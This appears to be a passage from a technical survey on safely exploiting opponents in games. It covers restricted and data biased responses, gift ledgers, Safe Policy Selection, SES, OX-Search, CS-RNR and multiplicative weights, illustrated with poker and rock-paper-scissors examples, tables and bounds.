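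The last method checks each new strategy directly instead of relying on the formula for safety. Before using a strategy, the agent calculates exactly how much a perfect opponent could win against it, and rejects the strategy if that amount is over the limit. A bad model can then reduce the agent's winnings but can't make it less safe. In Leduc, the check took 3 milliseconds, while computing the strategy took more than 6 seconds. Li and Huang tested the method over 36,000 hands in three small games, including against opponents who found a new best response whenever the agent changed its strategy. The agent's expected loss never exceeded the calculated limit by more than the solver's small margin of error. But the method needs an exact best-response calculation, so it doesn't work in games as large as no-limit hold'em.

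### Trusting the model only where there are data

A single value of $p$ treats every part of the model as equally reliable, but an agent may have seen its opponent's opening move thousands of times and its reply to a rare late raise once or never. Johanson and Bowling (2009) showed the harm this can do in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*. Their opponent was a slightly over-aggressive hold'em program that a perfect response could beat by 28 millibets a hand. They built a model from a million observed hands, with both players' cards visible. As they raised $p$, the restricted responses won more against the model but eventually won less against the program itself. The responses had *overfitted*, exploiting chance patterns in the observed hands rather than real habits of the opponent.

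With fewer than 100,000 hands of data, raising $p$ made the responses both more exploitable and less profitable. An agent would have done better to ignore the data and play an equilibrium strategy.

The source of the data also mattered. The program played the million hands against a player that never folded and otherwise called or raised at random, which forced the program into situations it would normally avoid. A million hands of the program playing against itself were useless for this purpose, because in situations the program hadn't reached, the model defaulted to predicting that it would always call.

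*Data biased response* sets a separate level of trust at each information set. If the agent has seen the opponent act $n_I$ times at information set $I$, it assumes that the opponent follows the model there with probability

$$c_I=P_{\max}\,\frac{n_I}{s+n_I}$$

and is otherwise free. The constant $s$ controls how fast trust grows, and $P_{\max}$ caps it. Where the agent has no observations, $c_I$ is 0 and the agent prepares for the worst, so it no longer needs a default guess.

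Johanson and Bowling tried this rule and three others. One gave full trust, up to the cap, after a single observation, and it still overfitted. So the problem came partly from the default guess and partly from frequencies based on very few observations. The other three rules were the formula above with $s=1$, one that gave no trust before ten observations, and one that raised trust steadily over the first ten. None of these overfitted, even with the cap at 1. The rule that raised trust steadily was useful with anything from 100 to a million hands. With 100 or 1,000 hands the extra winnings were tiny, but so was the extra risk as long as the cap was below 1. This rule even worked with the self-play data, though it won less than with the other record.

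The formula has a Bayesian interpretation when $P_{\max}=1$. An agent with a Dirichlet prior normally chooses the imaginary observations itself. Johanson and Bowling proved that data biased response is the best strategy when an adversary instead chooses up to $s$ imaginary observations at each information set.

For example, suppose an opponent has played rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice, and let $s=6$. The adversary can add six observations of its choice. If it adds six scissors, the totals become 6, 2 and 8, and an agent that always plays paper expects to lose 0.125 a round. An agent that plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3 expects to win about 0.04. It expects the same if the adversary adds six papers, and more if it adds six rocks. No other strategy guarantees as much. The ten original observations therefore justify leaning towards paper, but not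 always playing it.

### Planning for every strategy that fits the record

Another approach is to replace the single model with a set of strategies that fit the record, and then choose the strategy with the best worst case in that set. This is maximin over a restricted set, with the data choosing the set. Wang, Boularias and colleagues (2011), in *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling*, include every strategy $y$ that satisfies

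$$\sum_j f_j\ln\frac{f_j}{y_j}\le\frac{(k-1)\ln(N+1)-\ln\delta}{N},$$

where $k$ is the number of actions, $N$ is the number of observations and $f_j$ is the observed frequency of action $j$. The left side is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 if $y$ matches the record exactly and grows as the two move apart. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, the set contains it with probability at least $1-\delta$. The agent's expected payoff is then at least its security level.

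This approach can take many rounds to produce a profit. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors opponent's record matches its true probabilities of 50%, 25% and 25%, and let $\delta$ be 5%. The set includes uniform play until about round 240, so until then the agent can't guarantee a profit against every strategy in it and plays uniformly. As the set shrinks further, the agent's strategy approaches a best response.

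An ε-safe strategy loses at most ε in expectation relative to the game value, whatever the opponent does. With Wang and colleagues' method, the agent gives up nothing if the set contains the opponent's strategy, but the method doesn't separately limit the loss otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tried the method on a table-tennis robot that must choose a forehand, backhand or middle position before its opponent serves. They estimated its chance of returning the ball from 600 recorded serves:

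| Robot's position | Serve to the right | Serve to the left | Serve to the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forehand | 65% | 6% | 52% |
| Backhand | 4% | 39% | 12% |
| Middle | 41% | 56% | 74% |

For a robot returning serves, the maximin strategy is to prepare for a forehand 21% of the time and stand in the middle otherwise, which gives a return rate of at least 46%. Against someone who always served to the right, always preparing for a forehand would raise the return rate to 65%. Three volunteers each served more than 100 balls, and a planning program checked whether each position would have allowed a return. One volunteer served mostly to the right, and the robot's strategy moved gradually towards always preparing for a forehand. Another deliberately changed sides after about 85 serves. A statistical test detected the change at around serve 100, and the robot went back to the maximin strategy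 and started learning again. Three volunteers are too few to show how well this would work against people in general.

### A trade-off that no response can avoid

Li, Handina and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs*, proved that in some games an agent cannot both earn nearly the maximum when its opponent model is right and lose little when the model is wrong. They measure how much less the agent earns than it would with the best response to the opponent's true strategy, the same quantity as Savage's regret. The *missed opportunity* is the largest shortfall when the model is correct, and the *risk* is the largest shortfall when it may be wrong.

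In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the agent wins 1 if the two choices match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose the agent's model predicts that the opponent will always show tails, and let $a$ be the probability that the agent shows heads anyway.

- If the prediction is right, the best response earns 1 and the agent earns $1-2a$, so it falls short by $2a$.
- If the opponent always shows heads, the best response again earns 1, but the agent earns $2a-1$ and falls short by $2-2a$.

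The missed opportunity is at least the first number and the risk is at least the second, so their sum is at least 2 for any $a$. An agent can reach this limit by following its model with probability $\lambda$ and tossing a fair coin otherwise, which gives a missed opportunity of $1-\lambda$ and a risk of $1+\lambda$. Even an agent that always tosses the coin, which is perfectly safe, has a risk of 1 by this measure, because it fails to exploit an opponent who always shows heads.

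The general result depends on which opponents are plausible. Let μ be the size of the largest average payoff, positive or negative, that the agent could get against any of them, and let ν be the least that a best response would earn against any of them. Let η be the largest distance between two plausible strategies, found by adding up the differences in their probabilities. It is 0 if only one strategy is plausible and at most 2. An agent that follows its model with probability λ and otherwise uses its maximin strategy has

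$$\text{missed opportunity}\le(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu),$$

$$\text{risk}\le(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu)+\lambda\mu\eta.$$

In matching pennies, μ is 1, ν is 0 and η is 2, which gives the figures above. If all the plausible opponents are similar, for instance with η = 0.2, the agent can trust its model completely and the risk is at most 0.2μ. Narrowing the list of plausible opponents can therefore reduce the risk a lot, provided the true opponent stays on it.

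Conversely, Li and colleagues proved that for some games, any strategy whose missed opportunity is at most $(1-\lambda)(\mu-\nu)$ has a risk of at least $(1+\lambda)(\kappa\mu-\nu)$. The factor κ depends on how varied the plausible opponents are and reaches 1 when every strategy is plausible. If such a game is also fair (ν = 0) and every strategy is plausible, the two results match exactly.

An agent can hedge against a wrong prediction by mixing its best response with its equilibrium strategy, but some games allow a better tradeoff. Suppose an agent playing rock-paper-scissors expects rock, and a win is worth 1 and a loss −1. With any such mix, its shortfall from the best possible payoff if it is right and its largest shortfall if it is wrong add up to 2. If it instead plays paper with probability 2/3 and rock with probability 1/3, it falls short by 1/3 if it is right and by at most 4/3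 if it is wrong, for a total of 5/3. Mixing also gives a total of 2 in matching pennies, but the agent can't improve on it there because the game has no third action that would give it some protection while it exploits its prediction.

Li and colleagues also proved bounds for games in which the situation changes over many steps, but these are much looser. If each step counts for 10% less than the one before, the upper and lower bounds can differ by a factor of several hundred.

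### When the opponent is not trying to do harm

In a general-sum game, a self-interested opponent may not play the strategy that is worst for the agent, and the methods above can go wrong. If the opponent has an action that hurts the agent equally whatever the agent does, that action sets the security level. Every strategy may then count as safe, and an ε-safe method will play a best response to its model. With restricted Nash response, the modified game may have several equilibria, and trusting the prediction more can lower the agent's payoff even when the prediction is right.

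*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) uses two controls to limit the harm from a wrong prediction. The agent assumes that the opponent follows the prediction with probability $w$ and otherwise learns the agent's strategy and plays its best response. The agent's expected payoff must also not fall more than $r$ below its security level, whatever the opponent does.

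The example is a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors that adds lizard and Spock. Each move beats two others and loses to two. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, but some pairs of different moves also add 0.5 to both players' payoffs, and the other pairs subtract 0.5 from both. The agent predicts that the opponent will play rock, and $r$ is 1.5, which is large enough to allow any strategy. The method plays Spock with probability 0.6 and scissors with probability 0.4 if $w$ is below 0.6, and always plays Spock if $w$ is above 0.6.

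| Strategy | Against rock | Against a self-interested opponent | Against an opponent trying to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spock 0.6, scissors 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Always Spock | 1.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| Uniform | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Switching to Spock every time gains 0.8 if the prediction is right and loses 1.2 against a self-interested opponent. The expected gain and loss are equal when $w$ is 0.6, and Damer and Gini proved that the method always switches at the point where they are equal.

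The first row shows how an agent can do well by being predictable. The mixture makes rock as good for the opponent as any other move, so a self-interested opponent can choose rock, as the agent wants. The agent's payoff of 0.7 depends on the opponent choosing rock over paper, although both are equally good for the opponent. If it chose paper, the agent would get −0.1. Playing Spock slightly less often removes this tie and barely reduces the agent's payoff.

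The benefit can be much larger in games with more room for cooperation. In the Traveller's Dilemma, two players each name a number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 more and the other gets 1 less. In equilibrium both name 1 and get 1. An agent known to name 10 gets at least 8 against a self-interested opponent, whose best replies are 9 and 10. At worst, the opponent names 1 and the agent gets 0, which is only 1 below its security level.

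Damer and Gini tested this game over 100 rounds, with agents that predicted their opponent's play from its past moves and learned how far to trust the prediction. Against an opponent who knew the agent's strategy and played for its own benefit, their method did well, while restricted Nash response quickly fell to the equilibrium. Against an opponent who played to harm the agent, their method eventually returned to the safe strategy, but only with the limit $r$.

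### Games too large to solve at once

Restricted Nash response requires solving the whole modified game, which is impossible in no-limit hold'em. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) presents a method that searches only a few moves ahead at a time. The method uses the model for the opponent's moves within that range and estimates the value of later positions by assuming that both sides then play perfectly.

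The usual methods for safe re-solving don't work here because they are meant to stop a strategy from becoming more exploitable, whereas this agent deliberately accepts some exploitability and has to measure how much. In one small example the true worst-case loss was 3, but two standard methods put it at 3.5 and 2. Keeping the earlier parts of the game in the calculation solved this problem. The computation then grows with the square of the game's length, so the approach is practical for poker but not for Stratego.

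The exploitability limit of $p/(1-p)$ times the gain still applies, with extra terms for errors in the estimated values. In Leduc, the limit was very loose. With $p=0.5$, exploitability could have been as large as the gain, but it rarely reached a tenth of that size. The agent could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable.

Milec and colleagues also tested a version with no safety limit against SlumBot, a public program for two-player no-limit hold'em whose author gave them its full strategy. This version won 1.774 big blinds per hand, compared with 1.388 and 1.259 for two earlier methods. SlumBot would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. An agent without a copy of its opponent's strategy shouldn't expect to win this much.

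An agent that assumes perfect play beyond its search range can't plan to exploit mistakes the opponent will make later. Milec, Kovařík and Lisý (2025) illustrate this in *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* with a tiny game of Battleships. Each player hides a one-square ship on a two-by-two board, and the opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so the agent should hide its ship there. The earlier method missed this when it looked only one or two moves ahead, and scored 0.25, no better than equilibrium play. It had to look three moves ahead to win every time.

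Their new method also uses the model beyond the search range. It simulates how the known opponent would play against a few possible continuations by the agent, and uses the results to value those positions. It won every game of the small Battleships test while looking only one move ahead. In Leduc, one opponent never bet in the first round and never checked or folded in the second when it could bet or call. The new method won 2.3 chips a hand from this opponent, compared with 1 for the earlier method. Against 1,000 random opponents its advantage was much smaller, at 2.54 to 2.48. Its safety depends on the list of continuations, which in Leduc contained only two strategies, one very timid and one very aggressive. With so few, the agent couldn't find an unexploitable strategy even when it put no trust in the model.

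## Exploiting an opponent during repeated play within a risk limit

A restricted response fixes the agent's risk limit before play starts. If the agent will meet the same opponent for hundreds of rounds, it can instead start with a limit at or near zero and raise it once the opponent has made mistakes that lowered its own payoff or shown a clear habit.

### Gifts

An agent's play over a match of $T$ rounds is *safe* if its expected total payoff is at least $TV$ whatever the opponent does, where $V$ is the game value. Playing an equilibrium strategy in every round is safe. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) recounts that Ganzfried and Sandholm conjectured in 2011 that no program could exploit its opponents and stay safe. Ganzfried and Sandholm later disproved the conjecture.

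*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) defines a *gift* as an opponent strategy that is not a best response to at least one of the agent's equilibrium strategies. When the agent plays that equilibrium strategy against a gift, it earns more than $V$ at no risk. In the number game Plus One, for example, an opponent who writes 4 gives the agent $1.25 on average. The agent can depart from equilibrium play and stay safe only in games that contain gifts, where it can risk what it has already gained from them.

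In plain rock-paper-scissors, the agent can't safely exploit an opponent. Its only equilibrium strategy is to play uniformly at random, and every opponent action earns exactly 0 against that strategy, so even an opponent who always throws rock loses nothing on average. If the agent favors paper in some round, an opponent who throws scissors in that round and plays uniformly in all the others comes out ahead on average, so the agent's play isn't safe.

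### Keeping the ledger

If the opponent also has a fourth action, "forfeit", which gives the agent a payoff of 1 whatever the agent does, the game value is still 0 and the agent's equilibrium strategy is still uniform. However, each forfeit is a gift of 1.

The agent keeps a running total $k$ of how far ahead of the game value it is, starting at 0. In round $t$ it may play any strategy $x_t$ whose exploitability is at most $k_t$. After seeing the opponent's action $a_t$, it updates the total:

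$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u(x_t,a_t)-V.$$

No opponent action can make $x_t$ earn less than $V-k_t$, so the total never falls below 0. Adding up all the rounds gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}u(x_t,a_t)=TV+k_{T+1}\ge TV,$$

which is the definition of safe play.

Suppose the opponent forfeits one round, which gives the agent 1 to risk, and otherwise plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each. The agent can play pure paper for one round, for an expected gain of 0.25, or play the ε-safe best response with ε = 0.1 for ten rounds, for an expected gain of 0.05 per round and 0.5 in total. The second plan gains twice as much because the first third of the risk in any round brings most of the gain.

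If the opponent does favour rock, exploiting it successfully also adds to the total the agent can risk. An agent that keeps staking 1 a round on paper, its whole starting total, has an even chance of eventually losing everything and having to wait for another forfeit. One that stakes 0.1 a round has less than a 1% chance of running out, and it can raise its stakes as the total grows.

The ledger must use the average payoff of the agent's mixed strategy against the opponent's observed action, not the agent's actual winnings. Suppose the agent plays uniformly in the first round and the opponent throws rock. One time in three, the agent draws paper and wins 1. If it then stakes that 1 by playing paper again, an opponent who knows the rule throws scissors and wins it back. If the agent loses the first round, it plays uniformly in the second and recovers nothing on average. Over the two rounds,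 it therefore loses 1/3 on average. With the proper ledger, rock against uniform play counts as 0, so the agent has nothing to stake.

In poker, the agent sees only the part of the opponent's strategy that came up in the hand. In the version Jeary and Turrini describe, both players' cards become visible at the end of the hand. The agent assumes that the opponent would have done as much damage as possible in every situation that didn't arise, and adds whatever gain remains under that assumption to the amount it can risk.

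Ganzfried and Sandholm's algorithms differ mainly in how they spend the ledger:

- *Risk What You've Won in Expectation* (RWYWE) plays, in every round, the best response to its model among strategies with exploitability at most $k$.
- *Best Equilibrium and Full Exploitation When Possible* (BEFEWP) plays whichever equilibrium strategy does best against the model. Once $k$ covers the exploitability of a full best response, it plays that instead.
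- *Best Equilibrium Followed by Full Exploitation* (BEFFE) holds back until $k$ would cover a full best response in every remaining round.

After a single forfeit, the first two would both stake the whole 1 on paper, which is the less efficient of the two plans above. That makes sense near the end of a match, when the agent has few rounds left to spread the risk over.

### An allowance for games without gifts

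In plain rock-paper-scissors the ledger never leaves 0, so an agent that wants to exploit anyone has to accept some possible loss. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, had already found a way to keep that loss small. Their algorithm, *Safe Policy Selection* (SPS), keeps a similar running total but adds an allowance $f(t)$ in every round:

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=\varepsilon_t+f(t+1)+u(x_t,a_t)-V.$$

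The agent's allowance grows by $\beta/t$ in round $t$, where $\beta$ is the most it could lose in one round relative to the game value $V$. In rock-paper-scissors $\beta$ is 1, so the agent may risk 1 in the first round and receives a further 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third, and so on. Its total expected loss can't exceed the sum of these amounts, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds. The sum grows so slowly that the average loss per round goes to zero. Jeary and Turrini object that a real match ends, and the agent may still be below the game value when it does.

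McCracken and Bowling tested SPS on the entrants to the first international rock-paper-scissors programming competition. Of the 25 programs, 24 tried to predict their opponents and one played at random. In each tournament, every program played 1,000 games against each of the others. They took one predicting program at a time and used SPS to set how far to follow its recommendations. They compared this with *Hedge*, a learning rule that shifts probability between following the program and playing uniformly at random, depending on which has scored more. The scores are totals over all 24 matches, averaged over 50 tournaments.

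| Program (original rank) | Unmodified | With SPS | With Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iocaine Powder (1) | 4,123 | 4,116 | 3,932 |
| RussRocker4 (11) | 1,583 | 2,731 | 2,424 |
| Inocencio (23) | −3,546 | 1,177 | 1,148 |
| Peterbot (25) | −19,674 | 101 | −1,309 |

SPS significantly raised the scores of 15 of the 24 programs and didn't significantly lower any. Hedge significantly lowered the scores of five, all among the stronger programs. McCracken and Bowling think SPS did better because it can choose any strategy within its limit, whereas Hedge can only mix the two strategies it is given.

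The gain came almost entirely from avoiding defeats. RussRocker4 lost to Iocaine Powder by 519 on its own and by 14 with SPS. The limit of 7.5 applies to expected payoffs, so an actual loss can slightly exceed it by chance. In matches that a program won without SPS, adding SPS reduced its margin by about 4.5 points on average. Some reductions were much larger. For example, Knucklehead beat Peterbot by 803 on its own but by only 279 with SPS, perhaps because Peterbot responded differently to the change in Knucklehead's play.

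### When the agent's own strategy is exploitable

The ledger requires an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody has for a game like no-limit hold'em. The agent has only a blueprint that a perfect opponent could beat. Jeary and Turrini therefore measure gifts relative to the blueprint's worst-case payoff instead of the game value, and call this standard *prime-safety*.

By this standard, an opponent can give gifts even in plain rock-paper-scissors. Suppose the blueprint plays rock 1/4 of the time, paper 1/2 and scissors 1/4. Against an opponent who always plays scissors, the agent loses an average of 0.25 a round. Against one who plays rock, it wins an average of 0.25 instead, so it adds 0.5 to its running total of gifts. However, this blueprint has a weaker guarantee, since the agent may now lose up to an average of 0.25 a round over the whole match.

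*Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a standard that needs no ledger. A method has *adaptation safety* if the strategy it produces is never more exploitable than the blueprint it started from. The paper's example uses the same blueprint. Against an opponent who always throws scissors, the agent can switch to rock 1/2, paper 1/4 and scissors 1/4, and win 0.25 a round instead of losing 0.25. The new strategy does worst against paper, where it also loses 0.25 a round, so its exploitability hasn't changed.

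The protection this standard offers depends on the quality of the blueprint. An agent with a uniform blueprint couldn't adapt at all, while one with a terrible blueprint could play almost any strategy. Ge and colleagues argue that the ordinary standard is too strict for large games because the agent would be exploitable even if it never tried to exploit anyone.

### Safe Exploitation Search and OX-Search

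Two methods apply these ideas during play by re-solving the part of the game that the players have reached. *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, by Liu, Wu and colleagues, introduces Safe Exploitation Search (SES), and Ge and colleagues introduce OX-Search. Both methods use the opponent model only to estimate the opponent's private information from its play so far, not to predict its next actions. In poker, for example, an opponent who often bluffs is more likely to have a weak hand when it bets.

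For each information set $I$ at which the opponent could have entered the subgame, let $\hat p(I)$ be its estimated probability. Let $m(I)$ be how much the new strategy reduces the opponent's best expected payoff from there, compared with the blueprint. (SES measures the reduction from what the opponent would get by following the blueprint itself, which comes to the same thing in the example below.) SES maximises

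$$\alpha\sum_I\hat p(I)\,m(I)+(1-\alpha)\min_I m(I),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploitation. The second term alone is Maxmargin solving. OX-Search maximises only the sum, but requires that $m(I)\ge 0$ at every $I$.

The Coin Toss game shows the difference. Only the opponent sees the coin, and the agent guesses which side it landed on. The agent has the same poor blueprint as before, and its model implies a 60% chance of heads when the opponent plays on.

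| Method | Probability of guessing heads | Agent's average when the opponent plays on, if the model is right | Opponent's best average in the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| SES, α below 5/6 | 5/8 | 0.05 | 0.375 |
| OX-Search | 3/4 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| SES, α above 5/6 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.75 |

OX-Search uses all the slack the blueprint leaves, but no more. SES is safer than the blueprint for most values of α, but when α passes 5/6, it jumps to the same answer as unsafe solving. Whoever uses SES has to choose α without knowing where such jumps are.

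Liu and colleagues did prove a limit for SES. Its exploitability exceeds that of a strategy that plays the subgames as well as possible by at most

$$\frac{2\Delta}{1-(2\tau+1)\alpha},$$

where Δ measures the error in the blueprint's values. The quantity τ is the largest relative gap between the estimated probability of an information set and its probability at equilibrium. If the model puts some hand at twice its equilibrium probability, τ is at least 1 and the limit exists only for α below 1/3. The guarantee is therefore weakest against the opponents who are furthest from equilibrium, and these are usually the ones most worth exploiting.

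In one of Liu and colleagues' poker tests, α = 0.3 raised winnings from 5.2 to 6.2 and slightly lowered exploitability, from 29 to 28. With α = 1, winnings fell to 3.3 and exploitability rose to 55 because the model contained a small error. Another version used the model's predictions of the opponent's later moves. When it relied on them fully, it lost 89 and had an exploitability of 981. Using the model only for past play seems to make a method much less sensitive to errors.

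Ge and colleagues compared OX-Search and SES in Leduc and in a larger game, Flop Hold'em, with α fixed at 0.3. OX-Search was less exploitable than the blueprint in both games at every level of model error tested, while SES achieved this only in Flop Hold'em. OX-Search won about as much as SES in Leduc and more in Flop Hold'em. A real-time form of restricted Nash response won more than either in Leduc when the model was nearly right, but did much worse as the errors grew. All the opponents were close to equilibrium, so the tests provide little evidence of how much OX-Search would win against a very weak player. It would probably win much less than it could, since it assumes that the opponent will play perfectly from now on.

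### Checking every strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's exact check on exploitability is the last of three steps in *confidence-scheduled restricted responses* (CS-RNR), a method they published in July 2026. The user sets a budget, which is the highest exploitability the agent may have in any hand (0.15 chips in Leduc). The agent then repeats the three steps during the match.

The first is detection. The agent groups similar information sets, such as those in the first betting round where the opponent holds a king and faces a raise. Leduc has 12 of these groups, with 30 action frequencies in total. For each frequency, the agent keeps a *confidence sequence*, a range that is very likely to contain the true value at every moment of the match. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for only one look at the data, so an agent that checked one after every hand would eventually produce a false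 alarm. With confidence sequences, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%, provided the opponent's strategy is fixed and some simplifying assumptions hold.

The agent acts on a frequency only if its whole range is more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium value. It then uses the smallest deviation consistent with the range. For example, if an equilibrium player folds 10% of the time in some group and the range for this opponent is 30% to 46%, the model sets the opponent's folding frequency to 30%, which is 20 percentage points above equilibrium. Every group without a confirmed deviation stays at equilibrium in the model.

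The second step is to compute restricted responses to this model. The agent chooses among seven levels of trust between 0 and 0.9. In an 800-hand match, it reconsiders the level at hands 40, 80, 160, 320, 480 and 640. It moves down if its current level no longer fits the budget, and otherwise tries up to two higher levels.

In the third step, certification, the agent discards any strategy whose exact exploitability exceeds the budget and plays an approved one unchanged until the next check. The limit holds even if the opponent knows the agent's strategy.

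This limit applies to each hand separately. An agent with a budget of 0.15 could in theory lose 120 chips in expectation over 800 hands, whereas the ledger would stop it from falling below the game value. CS-RNR also doesn't check whether its exploitation is working. In 5,000-hand matches it ended up slightly behind against two opponents, by about 0.002 chips a hand, after confirming deviations it couldn't profit from.

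Li and Huang compared CS-RNR with a yes-or-no gate. The gate plays an equilibrium strategy until action counts suggest a weakness, then tries a response in 10% of hands. It switches to a full best response only when its winnings from those trials prove that the response is profitable. Against 24 opponents in Leduc, CS-RNR gained 0.209 chips a hand late in the match, 6.2 times the gate's 0.034. The gate lost overall to three opponents because it kept losing chips in trials and never gathered enough proof to switch. In Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with dice, CS-RNR gained 5.8 times as much as the gate.

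Both are far below the best possible gain of 1.169. The simple mixture of best response and equilibrium play, which has no such check, reached 13.6 times the budget.

Li and Huang audited the limit over 36,000 hands, using three kinds of adaptive opponent in Liar's Dice, Leduc and a larger version of Leduc, with five runs of 800 hands for each pairing of opponent and game. They found no violations. Because the limit follows from the method's design, the audit mainly checks that the program satisfies the proof's assumptions.

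### Too little evidence to act

The certificate keeps the agent safe but doesn't help it gather evidence faster. Of the 24 opponents, half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half had small biases spread over every decision, as human players often do. Confirming that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time instead of 10% requires about 1,000 observations, but in 800 hands the agent got only 40 to 155 for each group.

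With a detector better suited to long matches, CS-RNR confirmed weaknesses in 1 of the 12 subtly biased opponents after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000. In a larger version of Leduc, with five card ranks instead of three, it confirmed weaknesses in 0, 1 and 4 of 12 opponents at the same points. In the longest of these matches, its average gain was only 0.007 chips a hand, while a best response would have won 0.38.

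Large mistakes can also go undetected. Li and Huang built three opponents for the larger game that played perfectly except in a situation that rarely came up. A best response would have won at least 1.30 chips a hand from each of them. CS-RNR won nothing in 800 hands because those hands included too few examples to confirm the mistake.

In longer matches of 5,000 hands, the gate had a higher average gain than CS-RNR. Most of the difference came from one opponent, against which the gate allowed a full best response and won 0.65 a hand, while the budget limited CS-RNR to 0.20.

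### Spending risk on information

*Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, 2026) shows that when folds hide an opponent's cards, more data can make an agent more confident in a wrong answer. Suppose an opponent facing a bet either calls and shows its card or folds and hides it. If an agent uses only the hands that reach a showdown to estimate how often the opponent folds each card, its estimate will be zero, because none of those hands ended in a fold.

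Guo addresses this by having the agent steer some hands to a showdown and work out by subtraction what the opponent folded. If the deck gives the opponent a jack in 50% of hands, and jacks appear at a showdown in 20% of hands when the agent never folds, the opponent must have folded a jack in the other 30%. Steering is risky, so the agent may only use strategies whose worst-case result is within a fixed amount of the blueprint's. Guo calculates how often such a strategy can reach the situation the agent wants to observe. This frequency, the *safe observation capacity*, rises with the permitted risk, and rises fastest when that risk is small.

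A similar calculation works for the small game in which the opponent bets $10 or $1 with a king or a jack and the agent always holds a queen. At equilibrium the agent calls every small bet and a quarter of the big ones, which limits its expected loss to $0.75. It therefore sees the opponent's card after a quarter of the big bets without taking any risk. Each extra dollar of permitted risk per hand lets it call another 20% of the big bets. If the opponent bets big 60% of the time, the agent needs about 670 hands to see 100 of these cards at no risk, and about 370 if it may risk $1 a hand. One hundred cards give a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

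Guo tested a method built on this idea in poker against an opponent who folds too often on the last betting round. The method raised the gain that the agent could certify from 0.485 to 0.692, using a million hands, far more than any match against a person. The risk limit holds against any opponent, but the estimates are valid only if the opponent's strategy stays fixed during data collection.

### Opponents that feign a weakness

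The opponent who throws rock for 100 rounds to lure the agent into playing paper succeeds because it loses nothing on average while the agent plays uniformly. If the agent keeps a running total of what the opponent has given away on average, that total is still 0 after those 100 rounds, so the agent keeps playing uniformly. The opponent would have to give something away before the agent changed its play, and it could then win back no more than it had given away.

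| Method | The most a deceptive opponent can win in expectation |
|---|---|
| Best response to past frequencies | Up to 1 a round in rock-paper-scissors |
| Fixed ε-safe response, ε = 0.1 | 0.1 a round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds |
| Safe Policy Selection | About 7.5 over 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors |
| Ledger of gifts | Nothing beyond the game value |
| CS-RNR | Its budget in each hand |
| OX-Search | What it could have won from the blueprint |
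| SES | Possibly more than it could have won from the blueprint |

These limits protect the agent's starting position but not its profits. An agent that has won 99 rounds against an opponent that only pretends to favor rock may have winnings of 99, and the rules allow it to lose them all. It can protect some of the profit by staking less than the limit allows, which is also safe.

Li and Huang tested the trick. Their decoy opponent showed a strong bias until CS-RNR began to exploit it, then played a best response to whatever CS-RNR did. CS-RNR lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand over the match. The same program without a budget lost an average of 1.25 a hand, and its largest expected loss in a single hand was 3.24. Another opponent played a best response to the agent's current strategy in every hand. Its best result against CS-RNR was 0.063 chips in one hand, exactly what the certificate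 allowed, while it won an average of 1.79 from the version without a budget.

A third opponent played perfectly for 400 hands and then developed a bias. It posed no threat to CS-RNR, but CS-RNR didn't exploit it either. The 400 hands of good play stayed in the counts and delayed detection of the bias, so the agent was still playing its equilibrium strategy when the match ended.

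## Learning during play without an opponent model

An agent may be unable to model its opponent, either because it has never faced that opponent before or because the opponent changes strategy too quickly for the agent to estimate it. The agent can still track how well each of its own actions would have done so far and play the better ones more often.

Methods that learn during play without an opponent model try to keep *external regret* low. External regret is what the best single action would have earned against the opponent's actual moves, minus what the agent earned. Counterfactual regret minimisation relies on a similar quantity, but only while training against a copy of itself, whereas every round of learning during play counts towards the agent's actual result.

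### Multiplicative weights

The standard algorithm is *multiplicative weights*, also known as Hedge, which McCracken and Bowling used to mix two strategies. With $K$ actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, it works as follows:

1. Give every action a weight of 1.
2. Choose an action at random, with probability proportional to its weight.
3. After the opponent moves, work out what each action would have earned against that move.
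4. Multiply each action's weight by $e^{\eta u}$, where $u$ is that action's payoff and $\eta$ is a small positive number, the *learning rate*.
5. Go back to step 2.

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the opponent plays rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors. The weights of rock, paper and scissors become 1, 1.105 and 0.905, so the agent next plays them with probabilities of about 0.33, 0.37 and 0.30.

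After $T$ rounds, the agent's expected regret is at most

$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}.$$

The proof tracks the total weight. If the agent's expected payoff in a round is $g$, Hoeffding's lemma shows that the total weight grows in that round by a factor of at most $e^{\eta g+\eta^2/2}$. If the agent's expected payoffs add up to $G$, the final total is at most $Ke^{\eta G+\eta^2T/2}$. The final total is also at least the weight of the best action, $e^{\eta B}$, where $B$ is what that action would have earned. Taking logarithms and dividing by $\eta$ gives the bound on $B-G$.

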